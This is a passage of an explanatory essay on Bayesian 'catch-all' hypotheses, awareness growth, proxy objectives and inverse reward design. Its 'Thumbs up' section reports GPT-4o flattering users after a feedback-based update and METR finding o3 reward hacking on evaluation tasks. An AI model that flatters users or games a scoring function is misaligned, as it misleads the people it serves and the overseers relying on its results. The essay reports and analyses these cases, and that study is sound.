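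The recipient can choose a figure for P(C), perhaps by thinking about bets. The last factor, P(E | C), is harder to set. It is the probability of the evidence if the truth is something nobody has listed, which is an average over all the unlisted hypotheses, weighted by how probable each one is, and the recipient doesn't know what they are. Salmon wrote of the "utter intractability" of this quantity. For example, late nineteenth-century astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit shifted slightly more than Newton's theory predicted. General relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915, predicts the extra shift almost exactly, but countless other unformulated theories would have predicted something else, and an astronomer in 1890 had no way to average over them all.

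How much this matters depends on how well the listed hypotheses explain the evidence. Suppose the recipient picks up the parcel and finds either that it is thin or that it rattles. The table uses invented likelihoods and the starting probabilities of 45, 45 and 10 per cent. Its last two columns show the extremes, in which "something else" makes the evidence either impossible or certain.

| Evidence | Probability if a novel | Probability if poems | "Poems" afterwards, if P(E given C) = 0 | "Poems" afterwards, if P(E given C) = 1 |
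|---|---|---|---|---|
| The parcel is thin | 10% | 70% | 87.5% | 68% |
| The parcel rattles | 0.1% | 0.2% | 67% | 0.9% |

Poems explain a thin parcel well, so the recipient can be fairly confident of poems whatever the missing likelihood is. But nothing on the list explains a rattle, so if the parcel rattles, the answer depends almost entirely on that likelihood. Unfortunately, people are most likely to need the catch-all when nothing on their list explains the evidence.

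Earman raised the further problem that conversations with friends, idle speculation, dreams and other things constantly suggest new possibilities. If each new theory takes its probability from the catch-all, less is left for later ones. If the catch-all starts at 10 per cent and each new theory takes half of what remains, the tenth begins with a probability of about 1 in 10,000, only because people thought of it late.

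### Keeping only the ratios

Shimony's solution was to treat each investigation as having its own limited field of possibilities and to calculate probabilities only within it. Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn, two of the philosophers whom de Canson answers, have worked out a more formal version. They keep the catch-all but leave its prior probability as an unspecified number τ, somewhere between 0 and 1. If pᵢ is the probability that hypothesis Hᵢ would have on a list without a catch-all, its prior is now (1 − τ)pᵢ. After evidence E, its probability is

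P(Hᵢ | E) = (1 − τ) pᵢ P(E | Hᵢ) / P(E).

Nobody can calculate this, because P(E) contains both τ and the missing likelihood. But P(E) and (1 − τ) are the same for every listed hypothesis, so they cancel when one hypothesis is compared with another:

P(Hᵢ | E) / P(Hⱼ | E) = pᵢ P(E | Hᵢ) / pⱼ P(E | Hⱼ).

With a thin parcel, poems are seven times as probable as a novel, whatever τ is. Earman's problem disappears, since a reserve of unspecified size cannot be used up. When the recipient hears about short stories, they choose a prior for the new entry, work out how well it explains the evidence they already have, and scale down the older entries by the same factor. If short stories had the same prior as the other two and a 30 per cent chance of making a thin parcel, the probabilities would become 64 per cent for poems, 27 per cent for short stories and 9 per cent for a novel. Poems would still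 be seven times as probable as a novel. All these percentages are conditional on the book being one of the three.

Such ratios are enough for some decisions. If a bet on poems is called off when the book turns out to be neither poems nor a novel, the recipient can work out fair odds from the ratio alone. If they lose their stake when the book is something else, they also need to know how probable "something else" is. With a thin parcel and a 50 per cent chance of "something else", the probability of poems is about 44 per cent, not 87.5. Many practical choices resemble the second bet. A doctor who treats the likelier of two listed diseases exposes the patient to the side effects even if the patient has a third disease.

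### When the ratios change

Two economists, Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø, proposed in 2013 that awareness growth should leave the ratios between the old possibilities as they were. They called this rule reverse Bayesianism. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, state it in a general form. If P is a person's probability before their awareness grows and P⁺ is their probability afterwards, then

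P⁺(A) / P⁺(B) = P(A) / P(B)

for any two incompatible "basic" propositions that both had some probability at the start. A basic proposition contains no "not", "and" or "or". Without that restriction the rule would also apply to a proposition and its negation, whose probabilities always add up to one. Keeping their ratio fixed would freeze both, and leave no room for anything new.

In Steele and Stefánsson's main example, a person knows that a cinema will show a French or German film tonight and that it will be a thriller or a comedy. If it then occurs to them that the film could be a drama, this is growth by expansion, because their list of genres was not exhaustive. If they instead realise that the film's language could be easy or hard to follow, this is growth by refinement, because it splits each old possibility in two. If they thought German twice as likely as French, neither discovery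 seems to give them a reason to change that ratio. Ordinary Bayesian learning is conservative in a similar way. Someone who learns that a die has landed on an even number rules out 1, 3 and 5 but still regards 2, 4 and 6 as equally likely.

But a new possibility sometimes makes one old possibility more probable relative to another. Suppose a person sees their partner enter their best friend's house on an evening when the partner claimed to be working late, and becomes convinced that the two are having an affair. Someone else then points out that the two may be planning a surprise birthday party. An affair now seems less probable relative to the two being warm friends, even though both possibilities were on the original list.

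An example with invented numbers shows where the change comes from. The prior probability of an affair is 5 per cent and that of friendship is 95 per cent. The person gives a lie followed by a visit a probability of 1 in 2 if there is an affair and 1 in 200 if there is only friendship. After the lie and the visit, the probability of an affair is therefore 84 per cent. Someone then mentions a party, which reminds the person that friends plan parties. They raise the second figure to 1 in 20, and the probability of an affair falls to 34 per cent, although nothing else has happened.

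So "they are friends" had its own small catch-all of innocent reasons for the visit that the person had not considered. This limits the method of Wenmackers and Romeijn. They define a hypothesis by the probabilities it gives to the evidence, so they can rely on those probabilities when they compare hypotheses. A precise scientific theory may supply these probabilities, but most everyday hypotheses don't, and then the ratio between two listed hypotheses can also leave out possibilities nobody has considered.

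Steele and Stefánsson also give a counterexample for refinement. When the filmgoer realises that language difficulty varies, they recall that the cinema's owner is simple-minded and conclude that the film will probably be easy to follow. They associate easy language with thrillers, so a thriller becomes more likely relative to a comedy. A third counterexample, from the history of physics, is less clear. Becoming aware of special relativity, and accepting it, changed physicists' relative confidence in hypotheses about whether the measured speed of light depends on the observer's motion. But physicists had evidence and arguments for accepting the theory, so the change may not be due to awareness alone.

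A defender of reverse Bayesianism could divide these episodes into two stages. In the first, awareness grows and the ratios stay fixed. In the second, the person learns something that changes the ratios. Steele and Stefánsson reply that the second stage would be an odd kind of learning, with nothing to prompt it. Another defence is that the filmgoer was careless and should have expected a thriller all along. Steele and Stefánsson answer that the filmgoer could not have concluded this without first noticing that language difficulty varied.

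They then consider a weaker rule, which they call Awareness Rigidity:

P⁺(A | T*) = P(A).

Here T* is the smallest part of the new set of possibilities that covers everything on the old list. When drama is added to the list, T* is "thriller or comedy", and under the rule the old probabilities should still hold if we assume the film is one of those. In a refinement, T* covers the whole new set, so under the rule the old probabilities must not change, and the language example counts against this. Steele and Stefánsson leave open whether a rational person could break the rule in an expansion.

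Mahtani (2021), in *Awareness Growth and Dispositional Attitudes*, gives two cases that make reverse Bayesianism hard to repair. In the first, a guest is staying in a flat that Bob shares with his landlord, and hears someone singing in the shower. The guest gives a probability of one half to the singer being the landlord and one half to it being Bob. Bob is the only tenant the guest knows of, so "a tenant is singing" also has a probability of one half. Then it occurs to the guest that there may be another tenant.

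Under reverse Bayesianism, "the landlord" and "a tenant" must remain equally probable. Together they still cover every possibility, so each keeps a probability of one half. "The landlord" and "Bob" must also remain equally probable, so Bob keeps one half as well. That is the whole probability of "a tenant", so the guest must give the new possibility, the other tenant, a probability of zero.

In a 2019 manuscript, Steele and Stefánsson limited the rule to pairs for which the new possibility is evidentially irrelevant. A pair meets this condition if, for example, both members are incompatible with the new possibility. The singer can't be another tenant if it is Bob or the landlord, so Bob and the landlord stay equally probable. The guest may now raise the probability of "a tenant" relative to "the landlord", which seems right.

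In Mahtani's second case, which has the same structure, a person is about to see a fair ten-pence coin tossed and believes that tails always shows a lion. They then learn that some ten-pence coins show Stonehenge instead. The table compares the two cases, supposing that the new possibility is given a probability of 20 per cent.

| Shower | Coin | Before | After, by the limited rule |
|---|---|---|---|
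| Landlord | Heads | 50% | 40% |
| Bob | Tails, with a lion | 50% | 40% |
| Another tenant | Tails, with Stonehenge | Not considered | 20% |

The shower column is reasonable, but the coin column gives a fair coin a 40 per cent chance of landing heads. Heads should have stayed at 50 per cent, and the lion's probability should have dropped to 30 per cent. Mahtani acknowledges that the limited rule was not designed for cases like these, which combine refinement and expansion. But the earlier probabilities are the same in both cases, so no rule that relies on them alone could give the right answer in both.

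Mahtani explains this by arguing that people often have attitudes towards possibilities they have never consciously considered. Suppose the guest learns of the other tenant when an unfamiliar voice shouts from the shower. Someone on a first visit to what looks like communal housing would be mildly surprised, while a close friend who had stayed in the flat many times would be astonished. Neither had thought of another tenant, so their other beliefs must explain the difference. Perhaps both already had a probability for it, which they would have revealed if offered a bet.

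This account explains much about ordinary oversights, though Mahtani doesn't try to extend it to radically new concepts. It is also less useful beforehand than it may seem. Offering the guest a bet on another tenant would reveal their hidden probability, but only someone who had already thought of another tenant could offer that bet.

### What can someone know about "something else"?

De Canson thinks philosophers gave up on the catch-all too quickly. They argued that people have no basis for giving it a probability because they don't know what it contains. But suppose the person with the wrapped book knows that the friend who gave it loves experimental writing. That is a good reason to think the book is probably neither a novel nor poetry, even if the person can't say what else it might be. A physicist who knows how many past theories have failed may similarly have good reason to doubt the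 current ones. Henri Poincaré described this attitude in 1905, when he wrote of sceptics who saw the ruins of one theory piled on those of another.

She also argues that ordinary hypotheses can have the same supposed defect. Someone with no training in physics may understand "supersymmetry" and "quantum gravity" no better than "some other theory". The recipient of the book may know what novels and poems are but have no idea which this friend would prefer to give. In that case the probability of "something else" is easier to judge than the relative probabilities of the listed options. De Canson finds it curious that several critics of the catch-all elsewhere recommend a range of probabilities when evidence is poor, and suggests that a range might suit the catch-all too.

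These arguments show that a catch-all can have a well-supported prior, but they are less successful with its likelihood, which was Salmon's main concern. If the friend's taste raises "something else" to 80 per cent and leaves 10 per cent each for a novel and poems, the missing likelihood matters more. Depending on its value, the final probability of poems given a thin parcel could be anywhere from 8 to 87.5 per cent, whereas with the smaller catch-all it was at least 68 per cent. Good evidence that the answer lies outside the list therefore makes it harder to learn from the parcel.

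Knowing the friend can sometimes supply the likelihood as well. Experimental writers have published books as loose sheets in a box, so a rattle would be less surprising from this friend than from most people. Even if the recipient gives a rattle a probability of only 1 per cent under "something else", the catch-all ends up at about 96 per cent, because a novel or a book of poems is very unlikely to rattle. A rough guess is therefore enough here, but the recipient arrived at it by imagining a particular kind of book, and could now add "loose sheets in a box" to the list. They have no similar reason to expect an unknown kind of book to be thick or thin.

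A probability for the catch-all is also little help in deciding what to do if the catch-all is true. A doctor who thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a patient has none of the listed diseases has a reason to order more tests or delay a risky operation, but she can't tell from that figure which treatment would work.

Steele and Stefánsson question whether people have the catch-all in mind. They argue that to understand "everything else", a person would need some grasp of the full set of possibilities from which to subtract the ones they know. They admit that this worry may prove too much, since people have opinions about plenty of things they can't describe precisely. They accept that someone may include a catch-all but deny that rationality clearly requires it. De Canson believes that orthodox Bayesians need one, because they hold that the set of all possibilities never changes, so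 a new idea must have been part of some older, vaguer one. Awareness growth then means learning to distinguish possibilities that were previously lumped together.

### Track records

Records of past surprises can provide a probability for the catch-all without anyone having to imagine what it contains. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, reported that about 1 new dam in 300 failed when its reservoir first filled, although engineers typically did not calculate a probability of failure. The figure covers every cause of failure, including those nobody had anticipated. If an engineer's list of causes for a new dam adds up to a risk of 1 in 3,000, the record suggests that the list omits causes that account for most of the risk, or understates the probabilities of those it includes.

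The economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin, as Steele and Stefánsson mention, have built a similar idea into a formal model, in which a person bases the probability of the catch-all on how often they have been unaware of something in the past. Statisticians have related methods for estimating how many kinds of failure remain unseen in test data. These methods all depend on the next case being like the earlier ones, so a record of concrete dams is a poor guide to the first dam made of a new material.

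Kyle Stanford applied this reasoning to science in his book *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006). He argued that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of alternative theories that fitted the evidence of the time and were later accepted. He concluded that current fundamental theories probably have such "unconceived alternatives" too. One of his examples is Charles Darwin's theory of heredity, in which every part of the body sends tiny particles to the reproductive organs. According to Stanford, Darwin did not consider that parents and children might resemble each other because both developed from the same inherited material.

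In 2011 Samuel Ruhmkorff defended the objection that the failures of individual scientists don't show the same weakness in science as a whole, because one scientist may think of what another has missed. For example, Darwin published his theory of heredity in 1868, and within a decade Francis Galton had proposed one based on shared inherited material. Ruhmkorff also denied that Stanford had given good evidence of plausible unconceived alternatives to the theories that scientists accept now. Their dispute is partly about which record to use. The records of single scientists, of whole disciplines in the nineteenth century and of today's much larger disciplines could each give a different probability. Even if Stanford is right, his argument supports a large prior for the catch-all but leaves its likelihood unknown.

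In *The No Alternatives Argument* (2015), Richard Dawid, Stephan Hartmann and Jan Sprenger proved that a failed search for rivals to a theory can raise the theory's probability. The result holds only if the people searching are unsure how many rivals exist, and if a larger number of rivals would make both the theory's success and a failed search less likely. Some physicists have defended string theory, which has little direct experimental support, partly on the grounds that years of searching have produced no satisfactory rival.

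Suppose that physicists think it equally likely that a theory has no rivals or exactly four. The theory is true if it has no rivals, and if it has four, all five theories are equally likely to be true. The theory therefore starts with a probability of 60 per cent. The physicists look for rivals and find none. If each existing rival had a 50 per cent chance of being found, the chance of missing all four was 1 in 16, and the probability of the theory rises to 95 per cent. If the problem is so hard that each rival had only a 5 per cent chance of being found, the physicists would probably have missed all four, and the probability rises only to 64 per cent.

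The strength of the argument therefore depends largely on how difficult the problem is. Dawid and his colleagues recognised that a failed search is also some evidence that the problem is difficult. The calculation also needs a probability for each possible number of rivals that nobody has thought of, so anyone who doubts that such possibilities can have probabilities will doubt this starting point too. The argument is more convincing where there is a record of how quickly scientists found rivals to similar theories.

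### Judging "all other problems"

People without a useful record have to judge the size of the catch-all themselves, and experiments suggest that they do this badly. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) studied how people judge the reasons a car won't start. A fault tree is a diagram that divides the possible causes of a failure into branches. The full version had branches for the battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems, mischief such as vandalism, and "all other problems".

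One group of students saw the full tree, while two other groups each saw a version missing three of the six named branches. All the students were warned in the instructions that the named categories probably did not cover every possibility. They then estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each category.

Those who saw the full tree attributed 7.8 per cent of failures to "all other problems". One of the shorter trees left out the starting system, ignition system and mischief. People who saw it should have put 46.8 per cent under "all other problems" to be consistent with the first group, since that category now included the missing branches. They put only about 14 per cent there and gave most of the rest to the causes they could see. With the other shorter tree, the figure should have been 61 per cent but was about 23 per cent.

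Slovic and colleagues later described a second study that repeated this result. It also found that people who saw a shortened tree, with some causes left out, thought a car was less likely overall to fail to start. Professional mechanics with an average of about 15 years' experience were almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students.

A more charitable explanation is that people may reasonably assume a researcher's diagram shows the main causes, and so give the rest a low share. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested this by varying how credible the story behind the diagram was. They also tested whether people were unsure which category a cause belonged to, and whether they failed to think of the missing causes. They concluded that failing to think of missing causes was a broad threat to judgements of likelihood, and that ambiguous categories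 could add to it. A later paper, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, reported that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still did not adjust fully for the omissions.

The experiments compare groups of people, so they don't show what share of real starting failures has an unlisted cause. The missing branches were also familiar to drivers, and most of the students could probably have thought of ignition trouble, for example, with a little effort. It would be surprising if people did better with causes that nobody had thought of.

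## Can an unclear goal be treated as an uncertain one?

A goal can be incomplete, just as a list of causes can. The cholesterol program that Doshi-Velez and Kim describe has a proxy objective, a measurable goal that stands in for the one people actually have. Suppose the program has to choose between two drugs, and patients who don't take their drug get no benefit from it. The numbers in this example are invented.

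| | Drug A | Drug B |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in cholesterol among patients who take it | 40% | 30% |
| Share of patients who take it | 50% | 90% |
| Average fall among all patients prescribed it | 20% | 27% |

The program counts only patients who take their drug, so it chooses A. A doctor who wants the biggest fall across all her patients should choose B.

A larger trial won't correct this mistake if everyone in it takes their pills. Suppose results vary between patients with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. With 100 patients on each drug, the estimated advantage of A would be about 10 points, give or take 4. With 10,000 on each, the margin would shrink to 0.4. But A is 7 points worse across all patients, so the extra data would only increase confidence in the wrong drug.

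Once somebody asks about adherence, it can be treated as ordinary uncertainty. A trial that counts everyone prescribed the drug can estimate the average fall in cholesterol directly, and A becomes the better choice if more than 67.5 per cent of patients would take it. The new goal may still be a proxy, though, since patients want lower cholesterol mainly to avoid heart attacks and strokes.

### Thumbs up

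OpenAI made a similar mistake in April 2025 when it updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. Users complained that the new version flattered them. According to OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy*, the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Training adjusts a model towards answers that earn more reward. The ratings are often informative, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people also give a thumbs-up to answers that please them. Willison (2025) quotes the company's view that the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal.

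OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article on the episode, reports that offline evaluations missed the problem and that some testers thought the model seemed slightly "off". The company went ahead because the update did well in A/B tests, which give different users different versions of a product. But OpenAI judges those tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Testing more users would have measured approval more precisely without showing whether the model was flattering them, just as testing more patients would only have measured the effect of drug A more precisely. The testers' unease was better evidence, although nobody had told them to look for flattery.

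OpenAI withdrew the GPT‑4o update. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much emphasis on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That is probably a better proxy, but people can stay satisfied with wrong advice for a long time.

A system can also score well on a proxy by getting around the task, which researchers call reward hacking. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports tests of o3, another OpenAI model. It found reward hacking in 0.7 per cent of o3's runs on one collection of tasks, but in every run of one task from another collection, RE-Bench. METR thought the difference might be because o3 could see the entire scoring function on the RE-Bench tasks, but those tasks may also have been harder, and o3 was running with different supporting software.

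### Can the missing structure be supplied along the way?

The economist and AI researcher Herbert Simon thought that people routinely start work without a complete goal and fill it in as they go. *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (Simon, 1973) lists conditions that a well-structured problem should meet. It should have a definite test for a solution, which a machine could apply. The solver should be able to represent the starting point, the goal, the possible moves and any relevant knowledge, and to predict exactly what each move will do in the real world. All this should take only a practical amount of computation and search.

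Even chess does not fully qualify. "Best move" has a precise meaning, but nobody can calculate it for most positions, so a chess program maximises a proxy objective, an approximate score. The move with the highest score may lose the game.

Simon's main example of an ill-structured problem is designing a house. The client gives the architect a few requirements, such as the number of rooms and a budget. There is no test for a good house, and no list of every material and structure the architect might consider. But thinking about the heating reminds her that the house should stay at 70°F when it is −5°F outside. She now has a small, well-structured problem, and solving it leads her to other problems. Simon concluded that there was no real boundary between the two kinds of problem, and no reason to think that computers would need a new kind of method for ill-structured ones.

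He recognised that some requirements might never come to mind. When the Royal Navy designed battleships in the 1920s, it reduced this risk by consulting specialists in fields including gunnery, torpedoes, signals and navigation, and settling their conflicts at conferences. A hospital could similarly show its cholesterol program to a pharmacist, who might well ask about adherence. Consulting specialists can reveal only requirements that somebody already knows about.

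In *Design Problems and Design Paradoxes*, Dorst (2006) objects that Simon hardly explains how an ill-structured problem becomes a well-structured one. An architect has to interpret the client's wishes, and each interpretation affects the next, so two architects with the same client may solve different problems. Dorst also points out that two things can differ even if the boundary between them is vague.

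In the same year as Simon's paper, the design theorist Horst Rittel and the urban planner Melvin Webber argued that many public policy problems are "wicked", meaning that they have no definitive formulation and no clear point at which the work is finished. One of their examples is poverty. Someone who defines it as a lack of skills will propose training, while someone who blames a weak regional economy will propose investment. Finding a checkmate in five moves, by contrast, is a "tame" problem. *Why Horst W. J. Rittel Matters* (2006) attributes the difficulty to stakeholders who cannot agree on a definition, though they can sometimes tame the problem. *Interpreting the Distinction between Wicked and Tame Problems* describes wicked and tame as different types of difficulty, whereas Simon saw a continuum.

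Their disagreement matters if a couple commission the house, and one wants a workshop where the other wants a garden. The architect can't settle this by recalling what she knows about drainage and planning law. The couple can compromise, as the Navy's departments did, but they would be deciding on a requirement rather than remembering one. Simon's account is therefore more convincing for forgotten requirements than for contested ones.

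### Treating the stated goal as evidence

The most direct attempt to turn an unclear goal into an uncertain one is inverse reward design, a method for robots proposed by Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017). In their example, an engineer called Alice writes a reward function, which is a rule that scores a robot's behaviour. She wants the robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass, but she doesn't think of lava, so her function has no penalty for it. If lava lies on the shortest route, a robot that simply maximises her reward function will drive into it.

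Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the reward function Alice wrote as evidence about the one she meant. They assume that a designer is more likely to choose a proxy if it leads to behaviour that she would truly want in the environment she has in mind. In symbols,

P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β w* · φ̃).

Each route has features, such as the number of squares of dirt, grass and lava it crosses, and each feature has a weight. The reward for a route is the sum of its features, each multiplied by its weight. Here w̃ are the weights Alice wrote, w* are the weights she meant, M̃ is the training environment, and φ̃ are the average features of the routes a robot would take in M̃ if it followed w̃. The number β measures how good Alice is at choosing a proxy. If β is zero, she chooses at random, and if it is large, she nearly always chooses the best one.

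Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible set of true weights w:

P(w* = w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) exp(β w · φ̃) / Z̃(w).

P(w) is the prior, and Z̃(w) is the total of exp(β w · φ̃) over all the proxies Alice could have written.

Suppose β is 1 and Alice could have written only two reward functions. One sends the robot across 5 squares, 3 of them grass, and the other sends it around the grass across 7 squares of dirt. Each square subtracts 1 point. If Alice dislikes grass enough to subtract another point for each square of it, the grass route is worth −8 to her and the dirt route −7. The formula gives her a 73 per cent chance of choosing the dirt route's reward function. If she doesn't mind grass, the routes are worth −5 and −7, and the chance is 12 per cent. Since she chose the dirt route's reward function, the probability that she dislikes grass, with equal priors, is 0.73/(0.73 +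 0.12), or about 86 per cent.

There is no lava in the training environment, so the weight on lava is multiplied by zero for every route and cannot affect the calculation. If the prior made it equally likely that a square of lava was worth −10, 0 or +10 points, those probabilities stay the same after Alice writes her reward function, so the robot's program does not treat her leaving lava out as evidence that it is good or bad.

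This is not enough to keep the robot out of the lava. Suppose it can cross 6 squares, 2 of them lava, or take a detour across 10 squares of dirt. Lava is worth zero on average, so the direct route has an expected reward of −6 and the detour −10, and a robot that maximised expected reward would still drive through the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead had their robots plan for the worst case among a sample of possible reward functions. If the sample includes a weight of −10 for lava, the direct route scores −26 in the worst case, and the robot takes the detour. They acknowledge that such a robot would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold, and they expected that robots would need to ask the designer further questions.

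They tested the method in a simulated grid world. The training map was 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and the test maps were 5 per cent lava. Robots using inverse reward design ran into lava less often than robots that took the reward function literally. In a harder version, no feature stood for lava, but each square produced 50 numerical readings whose pattern depended on the terrain. The method still helped the robots avoid lava. Both kinds of robot did worse when the reward function relied on a program that classified every square as dirt, grass or target. The literal robots did worse because the program sometimes mistook lava for the target, and the robots using inverse reward design did worse because the true reward function was harder to infer from the program's classifications.

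### Goals that aren't on the list

Inverse reward design can therefore make up for some of a designer's oversights, but only if the robot's features distinguish lava from other terrain and the prior gives some probability to a reward function close to the true one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that the method would probably fail if the robot represented terrain only by amounts of red, green and blue, because their reward functions are simple weighted sums of features.

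For example, suppose that the colour values for lava were exactly halfway between those for dirt and the target. If dirt is worth 0.1 and the target 1, any weighted sum of the colours that gives both their correct values must value lava at 0.55, so it cannot also penalise lava. As the robot's program becomes less uncertain about the values of dirt and the target, its estimate for lava gets closer to 0.55 and its uncertainty about that estimate shrinks too.

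The cholesterol program has the same limitation. If its designers were picturing a trial in which everyone took their pills, their stated goal gives no evidence of how much adherence matters. Inverse reward design could represent this uncertainty if adherence were one of the program's features. Otherwise, the program may become certain that drug A is better.

The method also needs a realistic model of designers' mistakes. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, a 2018 successor, lets a designer write a separate reward function for each training environment and combines them to infer the true one. It assumes that these functions are independent of one another, given the true reward. Suppose Alice forgets that a noisy robot will annoy the neighbours, and so ignores noise in all ten of her reward functions. If each function doubles the inferred odds that she doesn't mind noise,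 the ten together multiply those odds by 1,024, even though she made only one mistake.

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) raises the more general objection that methods such as inverse reward design infer which of the listed goals is right without checking whether any of them is. In one of its examples, a person pushes a robot arm to make it carry cups closer to the table, but none of the robot's possible goals involves distance from the table.

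Their solution is to estimate β, which here measures how closely a person's actions fit the robot's possible goals. Suppose the person can push the arm in four directions. If she pushed at random (β = 0), each direction would have a probability of one quarter. If she keeps pushing in a direction that every listed goal counts against, any β above zero gives her pushes a probability below one quarter, so the best estimate of β is zero. This estimate is a warning that her goal may not be on the list, much like the warning that five positive strips gave the food inspector. It doesn't mean that she is acting at random.

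This warning may not appear if a wrong goal also explains the pushes. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018) describes a person who pushes a robot to keep it away from her body. The robot has no feature for distance from people, but the push also changes its distance from the table, so it learns to move closer to the table. Bobu and colleagues expect such mistakes to be more common when the list of goals is more flexible. They think varied human input would eventually expose the mistakes, because no single wrong goal would explain all of it. Even then, a low β gives the robot a reason to stop or ask for help but doesn't identify the missing goal.

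*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) assumes that the proxy will be imperfect and gives less weight to rewards that both models and people are uncertain about. This may help when uncertainty is a sign of a bad proxy, but not in the cholesterol trial, where everyone could be confident that A had the larger effect.

Even a list that contains every possible goal may not be enough. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) treat the true goal as an unknown function that scores every outcome between −1 and 1. The designer can give the system only limited information about this function. They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable system that pursues a fixed goal defined by outcomes will cause a catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractical amount of information. A catastrophe is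 a result below a safety threshold, which is no higher than the best result a system could expect if it acted without any information. They say that limiting the system's capabilities by the right amount would avoid catastrophe and still produce valuable results.

The thirty yes-or-no road conditions from earlier show how much information a goal might require, because they make more than a billion combinations. If the value of each combination were unrelated to the others, a designer would have to judge every one separately just to label them good or bad. Real preferences have patterns, so far fewer judgements might be enough. How much the result matters in practice therefore depends partly on how well people's preferences about familiar outcomes predict their preferences about strange ones.

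### Fairness and trade-offs

All these methods assume there is a true goal to find. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), another successor to the original method, states that the designer knows the true reward function implicitly. This is plausible for Alice, who would object to lava as soon as somebody mentioned it, but less plausible for a bank that wants to lend fairly.

Doshi-Velez and Kim counted fairness among their cases of incompleteness, but noted that researchers had formalised it and made rapid progress. Often the difficulty is that precise definitions of fairness conflict. Suppose a bank receives 100 loan applications from each of two groups, and 60 people in the first group and 30 in the second earn more than its income threshold. If the bank treats people with equal incomes equally and approves everyone above the threshold, the approval rates are 60 and 30 per cent. To make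 the same number of loans with equal approval rates, it must approve 45 people from each group, which means refusing 15 people above the threshold in the first group and approving 15 below it in the second.

If the bank's directors already agree on one of these definitions but haven't told the programmers, the programmers can reasonably assign a probability to each and then ask. If the directors have never decided, the clairvoyant from the first section could predict how they would vote next Tuesday, but the prediction wouldn't give them a reason to vote that way, and another hour of discussion might change the vote.

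Trade-offs between well-defined goals can be simpler. Suppose a hospital can adjust a diagnostic program in three ways, with these invented results for every 1,000 patients:

| Setting | Correct diagnoses | Patients whose identity could leak |
|---|---|---|
| X | 900 | 10 |
| Y | 860 | 1 |
| Z | 850 | 2 |

Y is better than Z on both counts, so the hospital can reject Z without deciding how much privacy matters. Choosing X over Y gains 40 correct diagnoses but exposes 9 more patients. X is therefore the better choice only if preventing one exposure is worth less than about 4.4 correct diagnoses.

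Doshi-Velez and Kim are right to call this incomplete, since the answer depends on an exchange rate that the goal doesn't include. But this differs from forgetting about lava, because everyone can see exactly what is missing.

The hospital could treat the rate as an uncertain quantity and use its average. Suppose it asks three patients how many correct diagnoses they would give up to prevent one exposure, and they answer 2, 3 and 13. The average is 6, which favours Y, but two of the three patients would prefer X. Averaging might be a sensible way to reduce error if the answers were estimates of a single true number. But they are statements of what three people want, so the hospital still has to decide whether to use the average, take a vote or do something else.

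Doshi-Velez and Kim add that such decisions may have to be made case by case. An HIV clinic might value privacy much more than an eye clinic would. Staff who can explain what makes the difference can add it to the specification. But if they can only judge each case as it arises, no single trade-off will describe their goal, and they may not be able to say in advance what would change the trade-off.

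Even one person may have no exact rate for trading accuracy against privacy. Philosophers sometimes test for this by making a small improvement to one option. Suppose a patient can't choose between X and Y, and still can't when X makes five more correct diagnoses. She can't have considered the original options exactly equal, or the improvement would have led her to choose X. Her hesitation could mean that she has no settled preference between accuracy and privacy, or that she has one and is unsure what it is.

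## Where do new hypotheses come from, and does explaining help to find them?

The food inspector's check on her model could show that neither of her hypotheses was any good, but someone still had to think that the strips might be contaminated.

Finding the right hypothesis can mean choosing from a list, searching a defined space that is too large to write out, or changing the space itself. Bayes' rule applies to choosing from a list, and computers can often do the search. Changing the space means adding a cause or quantity that none of its hypotheses includes, which neither Bayes' rule nor a faster search will do.

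Suppose the inspector records six yes-or-no facts about each dish, such as whether it contains egg and whether it arrives cold. These make 2⁶, or 64, kinds of dish. If infection depends only on the kind of dish, there are 2⁶⁴ (about 18 billion billion) possible rules about which kinds are infected. She can't list them all, but if her strips are accurate, testing each new kind of dish rules out half of the remaining rules, so 64 tests leave only one.

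Now suppose that the infection comes from one of the cooks, and that her six facts don't include who cooked the dish. She may notice that two dishes of the same kind give different results. But none of the 2⁶⁴ rules mentions the cook, so she can't find the cause by searching them.

BACON, a program that Pat Langley began in the 1970s and developed with Herbert Simon and others, shows how well a computer can search once people have defined the space. It rediscovered Kepler's third law from each planet's distance from the sun (D) and the time it takes to orbit (P). When two quantities rose together, BACON computed their ratio, and when one rose as the other fell, it computed their product. The table sets Earth's distance and year to 1.

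| | Mercury | Earth | Jupiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.387 | 1 | 5.20 |
| P | 0.241 | 1 | 11.86 |
| D/P | 1.61 | 1 | 0.44 |
| D²/P | 0.62 | 1 | 2.28 |
| D³/P² | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 |

A planet's distance D and period P rise together, so the program tries D/P. This ratio falls as D rises, so the program multiplies it by D to get D²/P. That product rises as D/P falls, so the program multiplies the two to get D³/P², which is the same for every planet. The search took only three steps, but people had already chosen distance and period as the quantities to compare.

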